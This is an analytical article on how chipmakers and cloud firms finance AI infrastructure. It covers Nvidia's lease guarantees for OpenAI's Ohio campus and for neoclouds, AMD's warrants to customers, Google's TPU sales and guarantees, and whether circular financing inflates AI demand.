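A landlord who borrows to put up a building needs to know that the tenant can pay rent throughout a 20-year lease, long after it has spent the money it raised by selling shares. In July the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of about $250 billion for a campus in southern Ohio. Constantin (2026) explained in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* that OpenAI had no investment-grade credit rating, so lenders would rely on Nvidia's instead. The guarantee would cover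 the lease and the construction debt. The companies were discussing finance for the chips separately.

Nvidia's shares fell by about 4.5% during the day after the report, according to Fortune (2026). By August Nvidia had cut its planned guarantee for the OpenAI data centre to less than $120 billion, covering only the first half of the campus (Patrizio, 2026). On 17 August it signed guarantees with a combined cap of $105 billion. Because these cover only about half of the campus, the guarantee for each gigawatt fell by only about a fifth, and Nvidia kept an option to support the rest later.

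### The PORTS-Pike guarantee

The campus, called PORTS-Pike, is on and around the site of a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County. SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investment firm SoftBank, will build and own the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Nvidia (2026) also announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, whose shareholders already included SoftBank and OpenAI, the campus's future tenant.

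The guarantee covers about 4.25 gigawatts of IT load, the power the computers themselves can draw. The whole campus would have 8 gigawatts of IT load and need about 10 gigawatts of new power generation.

SB Energy will build the first 4.25 gigawatts in nine phases, each with its own lease and guarantee. These are residual value guarantees, like Meta's at Hyperion, except that the guarantor, Nvidia, is a supplier to the tenant, OpenAI, and pays only if OpenAI defaults. Each guarantee sets a minimum value for its phase, including power and transmission costs as well as the buildings. This helps explain why the minimum values come to almost $25 billion per gigawatt, compared with $14 billion for Meta's 1-gigawatt campus in El Paso.

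Nvidia expects the minimum value to fall over each 20-year lease as OpenAI pays rent. The phases open between 2028 and 2030, so the first guarantees will probably have begun to shrink before the last one takes effect, and Nvidia may never have the full $105 billion at risk at one time. Nvidia pays for a shortfall only after a phase meets agreed conditions for being ready for service, so SB Energy and its lenders bear the construction risk.

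Nvidia published a form of the contract with its July accounts, with many of the figures blacked out. If OpenAI misses a payment, the process runs like this:

1. The landlord tells Nvidia, which may pay the bill itself to keep the lease alive.
2. If OpenAI becomes insolvent, or still hasn't paid and the landlord intends to end the lease, Nvidia has a set period to check the facts. It pays certain costs in the meantime.
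3. Nvidia chooses what happens next. It can take over the lease or name another company to do so, have the landlord look for a new tenant, have the landlord sell the site, or let the lease end. It can also pay to put off the decision for up to a year.
4. Unless someone takes over the lease, Nvidia pays any shortfall between the minimum value and what the landlord recovers.

While claiming from Nvidia, the landlord must also seek payment from the tenant's insurance and from the tenant's parent company, which has guaranteed the whole lease. Whatever the landlord collects from them reduces Nvidia's maximum payment.

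In exchange, the site must use Nvidia's equipment for at least 20 years, with limited exceptions. This makes the deal attractive to Nvidia because OpenAI will probably replace the chips several times in that period. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* puts the revenue from each generation of chips at $150 billion to $200 billion. At a 75% margin, the gross profit on one generation would exceed the cap on the guarantee. But Nvidia earns that profit only if OpenAI can pay for the chips, and the guarantee doesn't help OpenAI do so.

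### If OpenAI stopped paying

Suppose OpenAI defaults when one phase has a guaranteed minimum value of $10 billion, and the landlord finds a new tenant whose lease is worth $6 billion. Nvidia then pays the landlord the remaining $4 billion.

According to Universal Asset Owners (2026), OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia, so it now owes Nvidia $4 billion. Nvidia would lose nothing if OpenAI could pay that, but a default would probably mean that OpenAI had run out of money and couldn't reimburse Nvidia in full. A company with money to spare would be unlikely to default on its largest campus, because the landlord could demand the unpaid rent from its parent company.

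| $ billion | Value of the new tenant's lease | Nvidia pays the landlord | OpenAI reimburses | Nvidia's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI defaults but has the money | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| OpenAI fails, rivals need the space | 9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| OpenAI fails, demand weakens | 6 | 4 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI fails, demand collapses | 2 | 8 | 0.8 | 7.2 |

The table uses a recovery rate for OpenAI's unsecured creditors of 30 cents on the dollar, or 10 cents if demand collapses. OpenAI's promise to reimburse Nvidia is worth the full $4 billion only in the first row, the least likely case. In the last row, Nvidia is owed twice as much as in the row above but recovers less, because the collapse in demand has both emptied the building and ruined OpenAI.

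Nvidia also agreed that its claims against the tenant would rank behind the landlord's, which makes this worse. If it collects money on those claims before the landlord has recovered the whole shortfall, it must hand that money to the landlord.

Early release has a similar effect. The guarantee ends if OpenAI or its parent reaches an agreed credit rating, or provides a bank guarantee or similar security from a highly rated institution. Nvidia is therefore soon released if OpenAI prospers, when the guarantee was unlikely to cost it anything, but remains bound if OpenAI struggles. Chip sales are the only gains Nvidia can count on in good years to offset losses in bad ones.

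Nvidia's loss on the guarantee would depend mostly on the new tenant. Nvidia argues that many companies use its systems, so another cloud firm, lab or business could take over the site. The State of AI, a commentary site, objects that the guarantee matters only if OpenAI has failed, and that few companies might then want such a large campus. The first point is right but, as with Oracle's sites, demand would depend largely on why OpenAI had failed. The requirement to use Nvidia's equipment could also limit the choice of tenants, since a firm that runs mostly on its own chips would have less use for the site.

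If all nine phases were open and each recovered only 60% of its minimum value, Nvidia would pay up to $42 billion. If it then recovered 30% of that from OpenAI, it would lose about $29 billion, less than half of the $65.3 billion it earned in the quarter to October 2026. Nvidia could afford the payment today, but it would also have lost one of its largest customers, and other labs might be cutting their orders. The lost sales would probably hurt Nvidia more than the guarantee.

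### Nscale and the small guarantees

Nvidia also guarantees rents for much smaller companies. When Nscale, a young British neocloud, leased a data centre, Nvidia guaranteed the lease in exchange for warrants. The landlord gained the backing of one of the world's richest companies, and Nscale paid no cash for the guarantee.

Warrants are an unusual way to pay for a guarantee, because they are valuable only if the guarantee is never called on. Suppose a neocloud owes $100 million a year in rent for five years. Nvidia guarantees the $500 million and receives the right to buy $50 million of the neocloud's shares at today's price. If the neocloud pays its rent and its share price triples, Nvidia makes $100 million. If the neocloud fails after two years, the warrants are worthless and Nvidia owes up to $300 million, less whatever a new tenant pays. An insurer would normally collect its fee in both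 cases. Nvidia accepts these terms because it also profits from selling the chips in the data centre.

Nvidia's guarantees for neoclouds in July covered leases of five to seven years and could cost it up to $3.5 billion. The neoclouds had placed $712 million in escrow, an account that a third party controls, to cover part of any default. In the example, a proportionate escrow of about $100 million would cut Nvidia's largest possible loss after two years from $300 million to $200 million.

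Nvidia accounts for these guarantees as credit derivatives, like the default swaps on Oracle's debt. It has to estimate their value each quarter and include any change in its net income. In July it judged the value too small to matter, so the $3.5 billion appears only in the notes. Between May and July it also received $824 million of warrants in listed companies, and it deferred most of the gain.

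The smaller guarantees could grow quickly. EconoTimes has reported that Nvidia considered billions of dollars of credit support for an Nscale data centre that would serve Anthropic. *Huang* (Dina, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Nvidia was also in talks to back Firmus, another neocloud and an Nvidia customer, after investors declined to buy Firmus's shares and its planned listing failed.

### Nvidia's position in October 2026

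The maximum cost of Nvidia's guarantees rose from $108.5 billion to $118 billion in the three months to October, according to *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (International Business Times, 2026). The Ohio campus accounts for $105 billion of that. The other guarantees therefore rose from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion in a single quarter.

Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees by 25 October. It couldn't yet owe anything for the Ohio buildings, because no lease there had begun. Kress said in November that Nvidia's support for the campus applies only once the financing, land, power and computing purchases are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

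Nvidia has also made about $32 billion of commitments to neoclouds. This is what remains of the $540 billion total given by Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* after subtracting $390 billion, mostly for supplies, and the $118 billion of guarantees. The equivalent figure in July was $56 billion, including $20 billion of data centre leases that Nvidia had signed and expected to pass to other companies. The figure may have fallen because Nvidia has passed some of these leases on. If it guaranteed the new tenants' rent, it would still carry the risk, which would now be counted under guarantees.

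Some published totals combine these commitments. In October The Information reported that Nvidia had put more than $170 billion "on the line" for neoclouds. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, divides this into $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments and $7 billion of direct investment. The $164.5 billion equals Nvidia's July guarantees of $108.5 billion plus the $56 billion, so it includes the $105 billion for OpenAI, which is not a neocloud. Without OpenAI, the total is about $66 billion. This total still combines cash that Nvidia has invested or agreed to invest with rent that it will pay only if other customers don't.

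In August 2026 Nvidia also signed preliminary agreements with large investment firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and KKR, to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure over time. The firms would decide for themselves which projects to fund. Nvidia could choose to guarantee part of the value of some projects, so its total guarantees may keep rising even if it makes no more deals as large as the one in Ohio.

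### AMD's warrants for OpenAI and Meta

AMD has used its own shares to win customers. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD's accelerators over several years, and AMD gave it a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. In February 2026 Meta agreed to buy the same amount and received a warrant for the same number of shares. Each warrant covered about a tenth of AMD's outstanding shares at the time.

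The customers get the shares in stages. OpenAI earns the first batch when it installs the first gigawatt and the rest as it buys more, but AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, the last of which is $600. At that price, the 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion. Meta's warrant also depends on its purchases and on AMD's share price.

Neither customer gets any cash from AMD at the start. OpenAI could pay for more chips by selling shares as it earns them or by borrowing against them. The warrant includes no promise from AMD to lenders to a data centre with AMD chips, so it is less help to OpenAI in renting a building than Nvidia's guarantee.

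US accounting rules treat shares or warrants that a company gives to a customer as a discount, unless the customer provides something separate in return. If a chipmaker sells $60 billion of chips and gives the buyer warrants worth $6 billion on the day it grants them, the buyer has paid $60 billion for both, so the chips brought in only $54 billion. The chipmaker records $9 billion of revenue for every $10 billion it charges, as it would after a 10% price cut, but it still collects the full $60 billion in cash.

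The reduction in revenue depends on the warrants' value when the chipmaker grants them. If the share price later triples, the warrants may be worth $18 billion, but revenue is still $54 billion. The extra $12 billion never reduces reported profit, but it is a cost to the other shareholders, who own a smaller part of a more valuable company.

Giving a customer warrants lowers a chipmaker's reported revenue, but buying the customer's shares at a fair price does not. A chipmaker that pays $6 billion for shares in a lab swaps cash for an asset of equal value, so if the lab then buys $60 billion of chips, the chipmaker records all $60 billion as revenue. Both kinds of support make it easier for the lab to buy chips, but the accounting does not show whether either creates demand that would not otherwise exist.

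The two companies also face opposite risks. Nvidia's guarantees cost it the most if AI disappoints and OpenAI fails. AMD's warrants cost its shareholders the most if its chips sell well and its share price rises sharply. If OpenAI or Meta stops buying, that customer earns no more shares. AMD gives up part of its gains in a boom to win orders, while Nvidia keeps nearly all of its gains but would lose more in a crash.

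## Google's tensor processing unit deals

Google first built TPUs for its own data centres, then rented them to cloud customers, and in 2026 it began selling whole systems to other firms.

### Using, renting and selling TPUs

When Google runs its own products on TPUs, it records the cost of the chips as capital expenditure and depreciates it over about six years. It has to earn that cost back through advertising and subscriptions because no customer pays for the chips.

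Google's spending on the TPUs it rents out is also capital expenditure. The company records the rent as Google Cloud revenue when customers use the machines or, for subscriptions, over the contract term.

Google's capex excludes the TPUs it sells. Google pays suppliers and contract manufacturers for the hardware and holds it as inventory until the customer takes control of it. According to Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter, Google then records most of the revenue, also under Google Cloud, and spreads the part for installation, support and extended warranties over later periods. Some contracts include options that Google treats as rights of return, so it reduces revenue by an allowance for returned hardware.

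Suppose Google spends $6 billion on TPUs at the end of 2026. It can use them itself, rent them out for $2.5 billion a year, or sell them in 2027 for $9 billion. Running them costs $0.5 billion a year, which the buyer pays if Google sells them.

| $ billion | Google uses them | Google rents them out | Google sells them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex, 2026 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Operating cash flow, 2026 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
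| Free cash flow, 2026 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Free cash flow, 2027 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 9 |
| Operating profit, 2027 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Operating profit over six years | depends on Google's products | 6 | 3 |

If Google sells the machines, it recovers its money within a year, and the buyer takes on the risk that they stand idle. Renting them out earns Google twice as much in this example, but only if customers keep paying for six years.

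The table also shows why system sales hurt Alphabet's operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, when its capex was already larger than that cash flow. Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $10.0 billion in June and $13.3 billion in September. Pixel phones, which are also counted in inventory, probably explain little of the rise. Alphabet has signed "a limited number" of agreements to supply TPU systems. It recorded the first revenue from them in the second quarter and expects the significant majority in 2027, so it is buying parts about a year before most of the money arrives. Alphabet also warned on its second-quarter earnings call that TPU sales would put pressure on Google Cloud's profit margin in the near term (StatementDog, *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026).

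A growing stock of chips can lose value quickly. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, announced Google's third and fourth new TPU systems in a single year. If a buyer pulled out, Google would have to write the hardware down to the price it could still get. But Google could use unsold TPUs in its own data centres, which makes its inventory safer than that of a chipmaker without a large cloud business.

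### Anthropic and Broadcom

Anthropic is probably the largest outside user of TPUs. In October 2025 it announced that it would use up to one million of them, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars that would bring more than a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. Anthropic has since committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion.

Google pays Broadcom to help design TPUs, and Broadcom has also sold finished systems to Anthropic. In December 2025 Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said that Anthropic had ordered $10 billion and then $11 billion of TPU racks.

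In April 2026 the three companies expanded their arrangement. Broadcom said that Anthropic would get about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity through Broadcom from 2027, but that Anthropic's use of it would depend on Anthropic's commercial success. This capacity is therefore much less certain than the $121.3 billion.

| Date | Parties | Size | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic, Google | up to one million TPUs | Signed |
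| 2025 | Anthropic, Broadcom | $21 billion of TPU racks | Ordered |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Broadcom | about 3.5 gigawatts from 2027 | Signed, but depends on Anthropic's success |
| May 2026 | Blackstone, Google | 500 megawatts in 2027 | Venture running as Crux AI |
| By September 2026 | Crux AI, Google | $16.8 billion | Signed and in Alphabet's backlog |
| December 2026 | Meta, Crux AI | about 375 megawatts for five years | Under negotiation |
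| December 2026 | Meta, Google Cloud | possibly tens of billions of dollars | Under negotiation |

### Crux AI and Meta

Crux AI is a neocloud that owns TPUs. The investment firm Blackstone announced it with Google in May 2026 and promised $5 billion to put 500 megawatts of TPUs into the new company, according to The Information's *Inside Blackstone’s Bid to Rule Over AI Financing*. The company took the name Crux AI in September, and former Google executive Benjamin Treynor Sloss runs it, according to ServerNews' *Crux AI будет строить ИИ ЦОД и продавать Google TPU всем желающим* (2026). Google holds a minority stake.

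Crux has $5 billion of equity and a $22 billion loan, secured by its chips and customer contracts, from lenders including Goldman Sachs and Barclays. In late November it was asking them to increase the loan to as much as $29 billion, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Blackstone-Backed Crux AI Seeks to Raise Its Google TPU Loan* (Faisal, 2026). The full increase would raise debt from 81% to 85% of Crux's funding.

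According to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), Crux has a $16.8 billion contract with Google, which Alphabet counts in its $567.7 billion revenue backlog. The contract is larger than Alphabet's entire September inventory of $13 billion, so an inventory of that size looks reasonable if Google is preparing to fill such orders.

The arrangement lets Google get more of its chips into use without paying for all the data centres that house them. If Google had bought the equipment and rented it out itself, it would have recorded billions of dollars of capital spending and waited years to collect the rent. Crux's banks and Blackstone now wait for most of that money and bear most of the risk that rents fall. Google gives up the rental profit, apart from its share as a minority owner.

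Meta may become Crux's main customer. It was close to signing a five-year lease for about 375 megawatts, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* (Faisal, 2026). That is three-quarters of the capacity Crux plans to offer in 2027. A signed contract with Meta would reassure Crux's banks, as one did CoreWeave's, but it would also leave Crux about as dependent on one customer as CoreWeave used to be.

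### Guaranteeing other firms' leases

Google, like Nvidia, guarantees rent for young neoclouds. In one of its early deals, it backed the neocloud Fluidstack as a tenant of Cipher Mining, a bitcoin miner with a site and a power supply in Texas. The deal worked like this:

1. In September 2025 Fluidstack agreed to rent 168 megawatts from Cipher for ten years, at a total of about $3 billion.
2. Google promised to cover up to $1.4 billion of what Fluidstack owed under the lease. In return, Cipher gave Google warrants for about 24 million Cipher shares, roughly 5.4% of the company.
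3. Cipher sold $1.4 billion of bonds to help pay for the data centre, an amount equal to Google's guarantee.
4. When the site opens, Fluidstack pays rent of about $300 million a year, and Cipher uses it to pay the bondholders.
5. If Fluidstack defaults, Google pays. Alphabet says that under its data centre guarantees it can take over the lease for its own use or sublet the space. In some circumstances it can pay a fixed sum to end its obligation instead, and equity or cash from the other parties may cover part of the cost.

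The rent is about $1.8 million per megawatt a year, less than a tenth of what CoreWeave charges, because it covers the building and power supply but not chips.

If Fluidstack fails with $1 billion of the guarantee left, Google's loss depends on demand for the space. If Google is short of space, it moves its own servers in and pays about what it would have paid another landlord, so it loses very little. If it sublets the space for two-thirds of the rent, it loses about $0.33 billion. If nobody wants the space, it loses the full $1 billion. Each $10 rise in Cipher's share price adds about $240 million to the value of Google's warrants, but these, like Nvidia's, would probably be worth least in a slump that left the building empty.

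Google is better placed than Nvidia to give such guarantees, because it runs data centres and can use the space. That advantage disappears if Google has too much capacity itself. Alphabet warns of this risk, saying that if other firms fail to perform, it could be left with "excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy".

Alphabet's guarantees covered up to $16.9 billion of data centre obligations at the end of 2025 and up to $43.8 billion in June 2026. By September they covered up to $48.0 billion, with another $27.7 billion promised but not yet signed, according to *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026). Nvidia's guarantees, excluding the one for OpenAI's campus in Ohio, came to about $13 billion in October.

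Alphabet, like Nvidia, accounts for the signed guarantees as credit derivatives. In June it recorded a liability of $815 million for them, or 1.9% of the most it could have to pay, up from 0.4% six months earlier. Alphabet therefore still expects to pay only a small share of that maximum, though its estimate rose much faster than the guarantees.

Alphabet also guarantees orders for power equipment that takes a long time to make, so that energy firms can buy it before they finalise a contract to supply Google. edgar.tools' *Commitments and Contingencies* puts these guarantees at $5.7 billion at the end of 2025. They rose to $7.6 billion in June. By September, Alphabet's guarantees for data centres and power equipment together came to $98.5 billion. If that total includes the $27.7 billion of unsigned promises, the power guarantees tripled in three months to about $23 billion.

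### Google as Anthropic's investor

Google was one of Anthropic's early backers and is still a large shareholder. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that Google would invest $10 billion immediately and up to $30 billion more if Anthropic met certain targets. Alphabet's June accounts list $20 billion of future funding for an unnamed private company, almost certainly Anthropic. Google will provide the money in stages through 2030, as equity or loans, if the company reaches operational and financial milestones.

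In the same accounts, Alphabet values its stakes in private companies at $124.3 billion, most of which is in one company. It paid $47.6 billion for all its private stakes, and most of the difference is paper gains.

| Google's position | Amount | If Anthropic struggles |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | most of $124.3 billion, June 2026 | The shares lose value |
| Promised investment | up to $20 billion | Google keeps the money if Anthropic misses its milestones |
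| Supplier | at least $121.3 billion of future sales | Google may have to find other users for the capacity |

The milestones protect Google's cash, but if Anthropic missed them, it would lose a source of funding when it most needed help to pay its computing bills. Some of Google's lease guarantees may also expose it to Anthropic's financial problems. Fluidstack is building data centres for Anthropic under a $50 billion plan announced in November 2025, and could struggle to pay its rent if Anthropic got into trouble.

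Google also competes with Anthropic, because it sells its Gemini models to the same customers. If Anthropic lost business to Gemini, Google could use some of the spare TPUs for its own products. Amazon has similar investments in Anthropic but no model business of comparable size that could use its spare chips.

### Whether TPUs are cheaper

Nvidia's gross margin is around 75%, so a GPU that sells for $100 costs Nvidia about $25 to make. Google avoids paying that margin when it uses its own chips, but it has to pay Broadcom and cover the cost of designing them. Suppose a TPU also costs $25 to make and does the same work as the GPU, Broadcom adds $15, and Google adds $20 when it sells to another company. Only the Nvidia margin is a real figure.

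| $ per chip | Nvidia GPU | TPU Google uses | TPU Google sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Broadcom's margin | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Nvidia's or Google's margin | 75 | 0 | 20 |
| Cost to the user | 100 | 40 | 60 |

Nvidia's $75 also pays for research and software. Google has to pay for its TPU research separately, and selling to outsiders spreads that cost over more chips.

The buyer in the table pays 40% less for the chip, but the saving on a whole data centre is smaller. Meta's campus in El Paso costs about $14 million per megawatt without servers. If Nvidia's chips cost $35 million per megawatt, the whole site costs $49 million per megawatt. TPUs at a 40% discount would cut that to $35 million, a saving of 29%. The TPU site would be the better purchase only if it did at least 71% as much work per megawatt as the Nvidia site.

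The best-known outside estimate of TPU costs comes from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. In November 2025 it calculated that owning and running Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, cost Google about 44% less per hour than a comparable Nvidia GB200 system. A customer renting TPUs from Google could still pay up to about 30% less. Both figures are estimates of undisclosed costs per hour of machine time. The saving on a real task also depends on how well the customer's software runs on TPUs, and most AI developers have written theirs for Nvidia's chips.

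The Crux contract allows a rough comparison of TPU and Nvidia prices. If the $16.8 billion pays for all 500 megawatts, the price is about $34 million per megawatt. Nvidia expects $150 billion to $200 billion from each generation of chips at OpenAI's Ohio site. If that refers to the 4.25 gigawatts Nvidia has guaranteed, its price is $35 million to $47 million per megawatt. On those figures, TPUs would be about 5% to 29% cheaper, though the two contracts may not cover the same equipment.

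The price in Meta's talks with Crux is less clear, described only as "tens of billions" of dollars. At CoreWeave's rates for long contracts, 375 megawatts for five years would cost $38 billion to $47 billion, but "tens of billions" could also mean half that.

Google's results are consistent with its chips being cheap but don't prove it. Google Cloud made $11.1 billion of operating profit on $30.7 billion of revenue in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), a margin of 36%, up from about 24% a year earlier. But Google Cloud also sells office software, security and time on Nvidia GPUs, and its results exclude part of the cost of developing Google's AI models. Alphabet's claims for its newest TPUs are even weaker evidence, because its *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) compared them with Ironwood, its previous chip.

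Amazon makes a similar claim for Trainium, the accelerator designed by its subsidiary Annapurna Labs, saying that Trainium2 servers give customers 30% to 40% better value than its GPU servers. Amazon has mostly rented Trainium out through its cloud, so the chips appear in its capex and it has not needed an inventory like Google's. Google Cloud's chief, Thomas Kurian, said Google's chip business was twice as large as that of a rival cloud company, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. The most likely rival is Amazon, but the two firms may not count the same sales.

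Anthropic is unusually well placed to compare the chips because it uses TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs on a large scale, and it has kept buying all three. If TPUs were much cheaper for every task, Anthropic would have a strong reason to drop the others, but computing is so scarce that it may be buying whatever it can get. Google, Amazon and Nvidia are also investors in Anthropic, so its choice of chips doesn't depend on price alone.

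## Circular financing and whether it inflates demand

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell to firms that they also fund, so some of their own money may come back to them as sales. The Federal Reserve described how this "circular financing" works for chips in its November 2026 report. According to 樊's summary, chipmakers often guarantee the future value of GPUs that an AI firm has pledged as security for a loan, and the chipmaker or a hyperscaler often buys shares in the same firm.

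Circular financing is any arrangement in which a firm funds or guarantees a customer or supplier it also trades with, so that money can return to it as revenue. Critics say such deals make demand for AI look larger than it is.

### What makes a deal circular

Ordinary vendor financing, such as a carmaker's loan to a buyer, also fits that definition, because the carmaker lends the money and gets it back as a sale. But the buyer repays the loan out of wages that don't come from the carmaker, so the sale still reflects real demand. People usually call financing circular when the seller's money is a large part of what the customer has to spend.

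Suppose a lab spends $50 billion a year on computing. Its users pay it $20 billion, its suppliers buy $15 billion of its shares, and other investors provide the remaining $15 billion. Users have paid for 40% of the suppliers' sales to the lab, and the suppliers have paid for 30%. If users' payments rise to $50 billion, the lab can pay for the same computing without investors. If they stay at $20 billion and all the investors, including the suppliers, stop paying, the suppliers lose 60% of their sales to the lab, twice the share they were funding.

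A firm can also own part of a customer without paying for its purchases. If Nvidia buys a customer's existing shares on the stock exchange, the money goes to the sellers, not the customer. Some investors want something other than sales. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, for example, gave Microsoft the right to use OpenAI's models in its own products.

Round-trip sales are a kind of fraud in which two firms buy things they don't need from each other so that both can report revenue. If one pays $100 million for software and the other pays $100 million back for consulting, each reports an extra $100 million in revenue but neither has any more cash. Under US accounting rules, a firm can't count a sale that has no commercial substance as revenue. The AI deals are different because suppliers deliver working chips, labs use them to serve real users, and the firms publish at least some of the terms.

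A legal deal can still be misleading. Suppose Nvidia buys $10 billion of new shares in a lab, and the lab spends all of the money on Nvidia's chips. At Nvidia's margin of about 75%, those chips cost it $2.5 billion. Nvidia reports $10 billion of revenue and $7.5 billion of gross profit, but its cash falls by $2.5 billion. In effect, it has swapped chips that cost $2.5 billion for a stake in the lab.

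If the lab then fails, Nvidia has lost only that $2.5 billion in cash, but its accounts show a $7.5 billion profit in one year and a $10 billion loss in a later one. Operating profit includes the $7.5 billion profit but not the $10 billion loss, because it excludes gains and losses on shares. An investor who judged Nvidia by its operating profit would count the sale as a success and miss the loss on the shares.

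### The argument

The case that circular deals inflate demand has four premises:

1. Suppliers fund their customers.
2. The money returns to the suppliers as revenue.
3. The customers could not have bought as much without it.
4. Final demand, meaning what users pay, will not cover the cost.

The first two are also true of car loans, so they show little by themselves. If the third is false, the suppliers would have made the sales anyway. If the fourth is false, the sales came early but were justified.

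The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviewed 14 circular deals made since 2023, which combined about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt with $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*). Hyperscalers were the leading investors, and the firms that received the money owe about $320 billion of the debt (Stan, 2026, *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*).

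If those firms spent all of that equity and debt on their commitments, they would cover about 44% of the total. The other $780 billion would have to come from users or new investors. The 14 deals include only those that companies have made public, and a handful of firms account for most of the money, so the result depends heavily on how those few firms perform.

### How much of Nvidia's revenue could be its own money

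Nvidia's share purchases allow a rough estimate for the second premise. Osmonbekov reported that Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other firms' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, up from $4.95 billion in the same months of 2025. Its revenue over those nine months was about $294 billion, including the $96.2 billion and $115.8 billion it reported for the last two quarters. If every dollar it invested had come back as an order for chips, Nvidia's own money would have paid for about 20% of its sales.

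That overestimates what the share purchases brought back, because some of the recipients buy no chips. Nvidia says its investments focus on frontier labs, "infrastructure financiers" and other private companies. SB Energy, for example, owns buildings and power supplies. It will build the Ohio campus for OpenAI, which will arrange the chips.

The labs also rent most of their computing, so a good part of their money goes on buildings, electricity and the cloud firms' profits. In the earlier example of a 100-megawatt contract, the customer paid $10 billion over five years and the servers cost $5 billion, so at most half of the money could have reached the chipmaker. If a quarter of Nvidia's $58.1 billion went to firms that buy no chips, and half of the rest came back to Nvidia, that would be about $22 billion, or 7% of its revenue.

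Share purchases are only part of Nvidia's support. Nvidia pays no cash when it signs a guarantee, yet the guarantee can let a neocloud borrow several times as much as it otherwise could. The guarantee for the Ohio campus has produced no chip sales so far, since the first buildings open in 2028. Nvidia's other guarantees, about $13 billion, and its $32 billion of commitments to neoclouds may already be helping customers buy chips. Adding both to the share purchases at full value gives $103 billion, or 35% of revenue. That figure is surely too high, because it counts promises as money already paid.

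It is harder to say whether letting customers pay later counts as circular financing. Much of the recent rise in what customers owe Nvidia reflects higher sales, and Nvidia gives extra time only to customers with high credit ratings, who could probably have borrowed the money elsewhere.

Even at 35%, about two-thirds of Nvidia's sales would not depend on its own support. But the range leaves out other suppliers' money. For instance, Amazon's investment in OpenAI can reach Nvidia when OpenAI pays Oracle for computing and Oracle buys chips to provide it. An estimate for the whole industry would have to follow all these payments without counting the same dollar twice, and the firms don't publish enough information to do that.

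### Whether the customers could have bought anyway

The small neoclouds are the best evidence for the third premise. Investors declined to buy shares in Firmus, and Nvidia then entered talks to back it. Nscale needed Nvidia's support to lease a data centre. Even OpenAI, which raises more money than almost any other private company, could not offer the landlord in Ohio an investment-grade credit rating.

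Other customers don't need supplier financing. Hyperscalers bought about half of what Nvidia sold between May and July, mostly with their own cash and ordinary bonds. Anthropic has enough cash to cover its next year of commitments. Even CoreWeave, which has a junk credit rating, had far more offers than it needed for a loan backed by a contract with Meta. But the hyperscalers buy some of those chips to serve OpenAI and Anthropic, which account for between a quarter and a half of the big clouds' backlogs. So part of the hyperscalers' demand depends on labs that suppliers have funded.

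The chip shortage is a better argument against the critics. When Nvidia can sell everything it makes, a guarantee for one neocloud changes who gets the chips but has little effect on how many Nvidia sells. Funding customers could still raise Nvidia's prices by adding bidders. It could also help Nvidia by spreading sales among customers that, unlike Google and Amazon, don't design their own chips.

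However, suppliers' money pays for some of the labs' orders, and those orders help cause the shortage, so the shortage is not independent evidence that demand is real. If suppliers stopped funding customers, prices would fall somewhat, but nobody outside the firms can say by how much. Losing perhaps a tenth of orders might only shorten the queue. But if other investors took the withdrawal as a warning and left too, as in the example of the lab, prices could fall much further.

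### Whether users will pay enough

The fourth premise is about the future, and circular deals make it harder to judge. Boris Vujčić, the European Central Bank's vice-president, wrote in its November 2026 review that circular financing "is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". Intrinsic demand here means what customers would buy with money they had earned or could raise independently. A supplier's sales are usually good evidence of this demand, but when a lab pays with its supplier's money, the sale is evidence only that the lab had money to spend.

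Users' payments to the labs are a cleaner measure of demand, but still an imperfect one. A lab that charges less than its costs will attract users who would leave at a higher price, and its investors pay the difference. Anthropic still made a small operating loss in the third quarter of 2026.

The labs have promised to spend far more than their users have promised to pay them, which supports the critics. Anthropic has committed to spend about 80 times what its customers had signed up to pay it as of June. This comparison overstates the gap, because contracted revenue excludes most subscriptions, which renew monthly, and the many businesses that pay as they go. The labs' sales have also grown very quickly, but those sales have to keep growing for the labs to meet contracts that run for up to ten years. The premise is neither proved nor refuted, and it matters more than the other three, because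 strong final demand would make most circular deals harmless.

### Nvidia's answer

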